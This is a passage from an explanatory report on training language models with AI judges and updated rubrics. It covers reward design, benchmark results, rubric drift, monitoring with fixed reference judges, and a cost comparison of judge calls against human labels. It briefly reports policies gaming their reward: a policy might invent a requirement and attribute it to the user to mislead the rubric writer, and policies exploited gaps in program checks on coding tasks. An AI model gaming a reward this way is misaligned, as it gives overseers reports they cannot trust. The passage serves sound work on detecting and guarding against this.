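v(1 − v)

The first reward is highest when half the answers meet the criterion and zero when all or none do. But a criterion that favoured the worse half would get the same reward. The researchers therefore add a second reward for criteria that rank seven other answers to a prompt in their known order of quality.

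They tested this with Qwen3-8B as the policy. Its win rate rose from 38.5% to 67.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 9.0% to 21.0% on Arena-Hard-V2. With fixed rubrics written by a 235-billion-parameter model, it reached 58.5% and 15.7%. In a second round of training, an updated rubric writer brought larger gains than the old one on all four writing benchmarks. AI judges scored these benchmarks, but the policies also improved on maths, science and coding tests. WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, now uses a model trained this way to answer search queries. In a trial, its users searched more and stayed longer, which doesn't show that the answers were more accurate.

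The model that applies the criteria stays fixed, so any weakness it has remains. A rubric writer that reads the policy's answers could also be misled by them. For example, it might add a requirement that the policy invented and attributed to the user.

Repeated updates can go wrong even when each one seems reasonable. In a case from *HarnessRL* (2026), every change to the training set-up addressed a problem found at that step, yet the reward drifted away from the answers' true quality. The rubric had lost some criteria and later regained them, and the researchers blamed the changed rubric for the drift. They recommend comparing the old and new rubrics on the same recorded answers before switching. *MetaRubric* (2026) clarifies ambiguous criteria between stages of training without changing their core meaning, and uses held-out cases for validation. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and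 Rubric* (2026) argues that updates on a fixed schedule can come too early or too late, and instead updates the rubric when it no longer separates the answers well.

Each update to the judge or its rubric changes what the reward measures, so scores from before and after the update are not comparable. The team needs to keep one rubric and one reference judge unchanged for monitoring.

### Comparing the costs

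Updating rubrics can greatly increase the number of judge calls. *EvoRubrics* (2026) reports about 80 calls per step for its method, compared with 32 for fixed rubrics. The extra verdicts in *RAR²* added less than 3% to training time because they ran in parallel, but they still used about five times as much judge computation as single verdicts.

Consider a run of 600 steps with 256 answers per step. Assume, for illustration, that a training verdict costs a tenth of a cent, a reference verdict two cents and a human label $1 to $10. The team runs 15 checks during training, each the same size as those in the monitoring example:

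| Use | Verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge, once per answer | 153,600 | $154 |
| Training judge, five times per answer | 768,000 | $768 |
| Reference judge, 300 answers per check | 4,500 | $90 |
| People, 50 answers per check | 750 | $750–$7,500 |
| Reference judge on every training answer | 153,600 | $3,072 |
| People on every training answer | 153,600 | $154,000–$1.5 million |

Human reading is the most expensive part of the monitoring, but it costs about 200 times less than having people supply the whole reward. It may also cost little compared with the training. Liu and colleagues' runs with a reasoning judge took about five days on 64 GPUs, or 7,680 GPU-hours, which would cost about $15,000 at $2 an hour. A team that can afford such a run can usually afford to have people read 750 answers.

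Once written, a program can check each answer at almost no cost. Writing it may take expert time, and policies can exploit gaps in programs too, as they did in the coding tasks. But persuasive wording is less likely to get a bad answer past a hidden test suite or a record of what an agent did than past a judge. If a program can check only part of a task, the team can leave the rest to the judge. The team can also include some problems with known answers in its regular checks, to catch a fall in accuracy that the judges miss.
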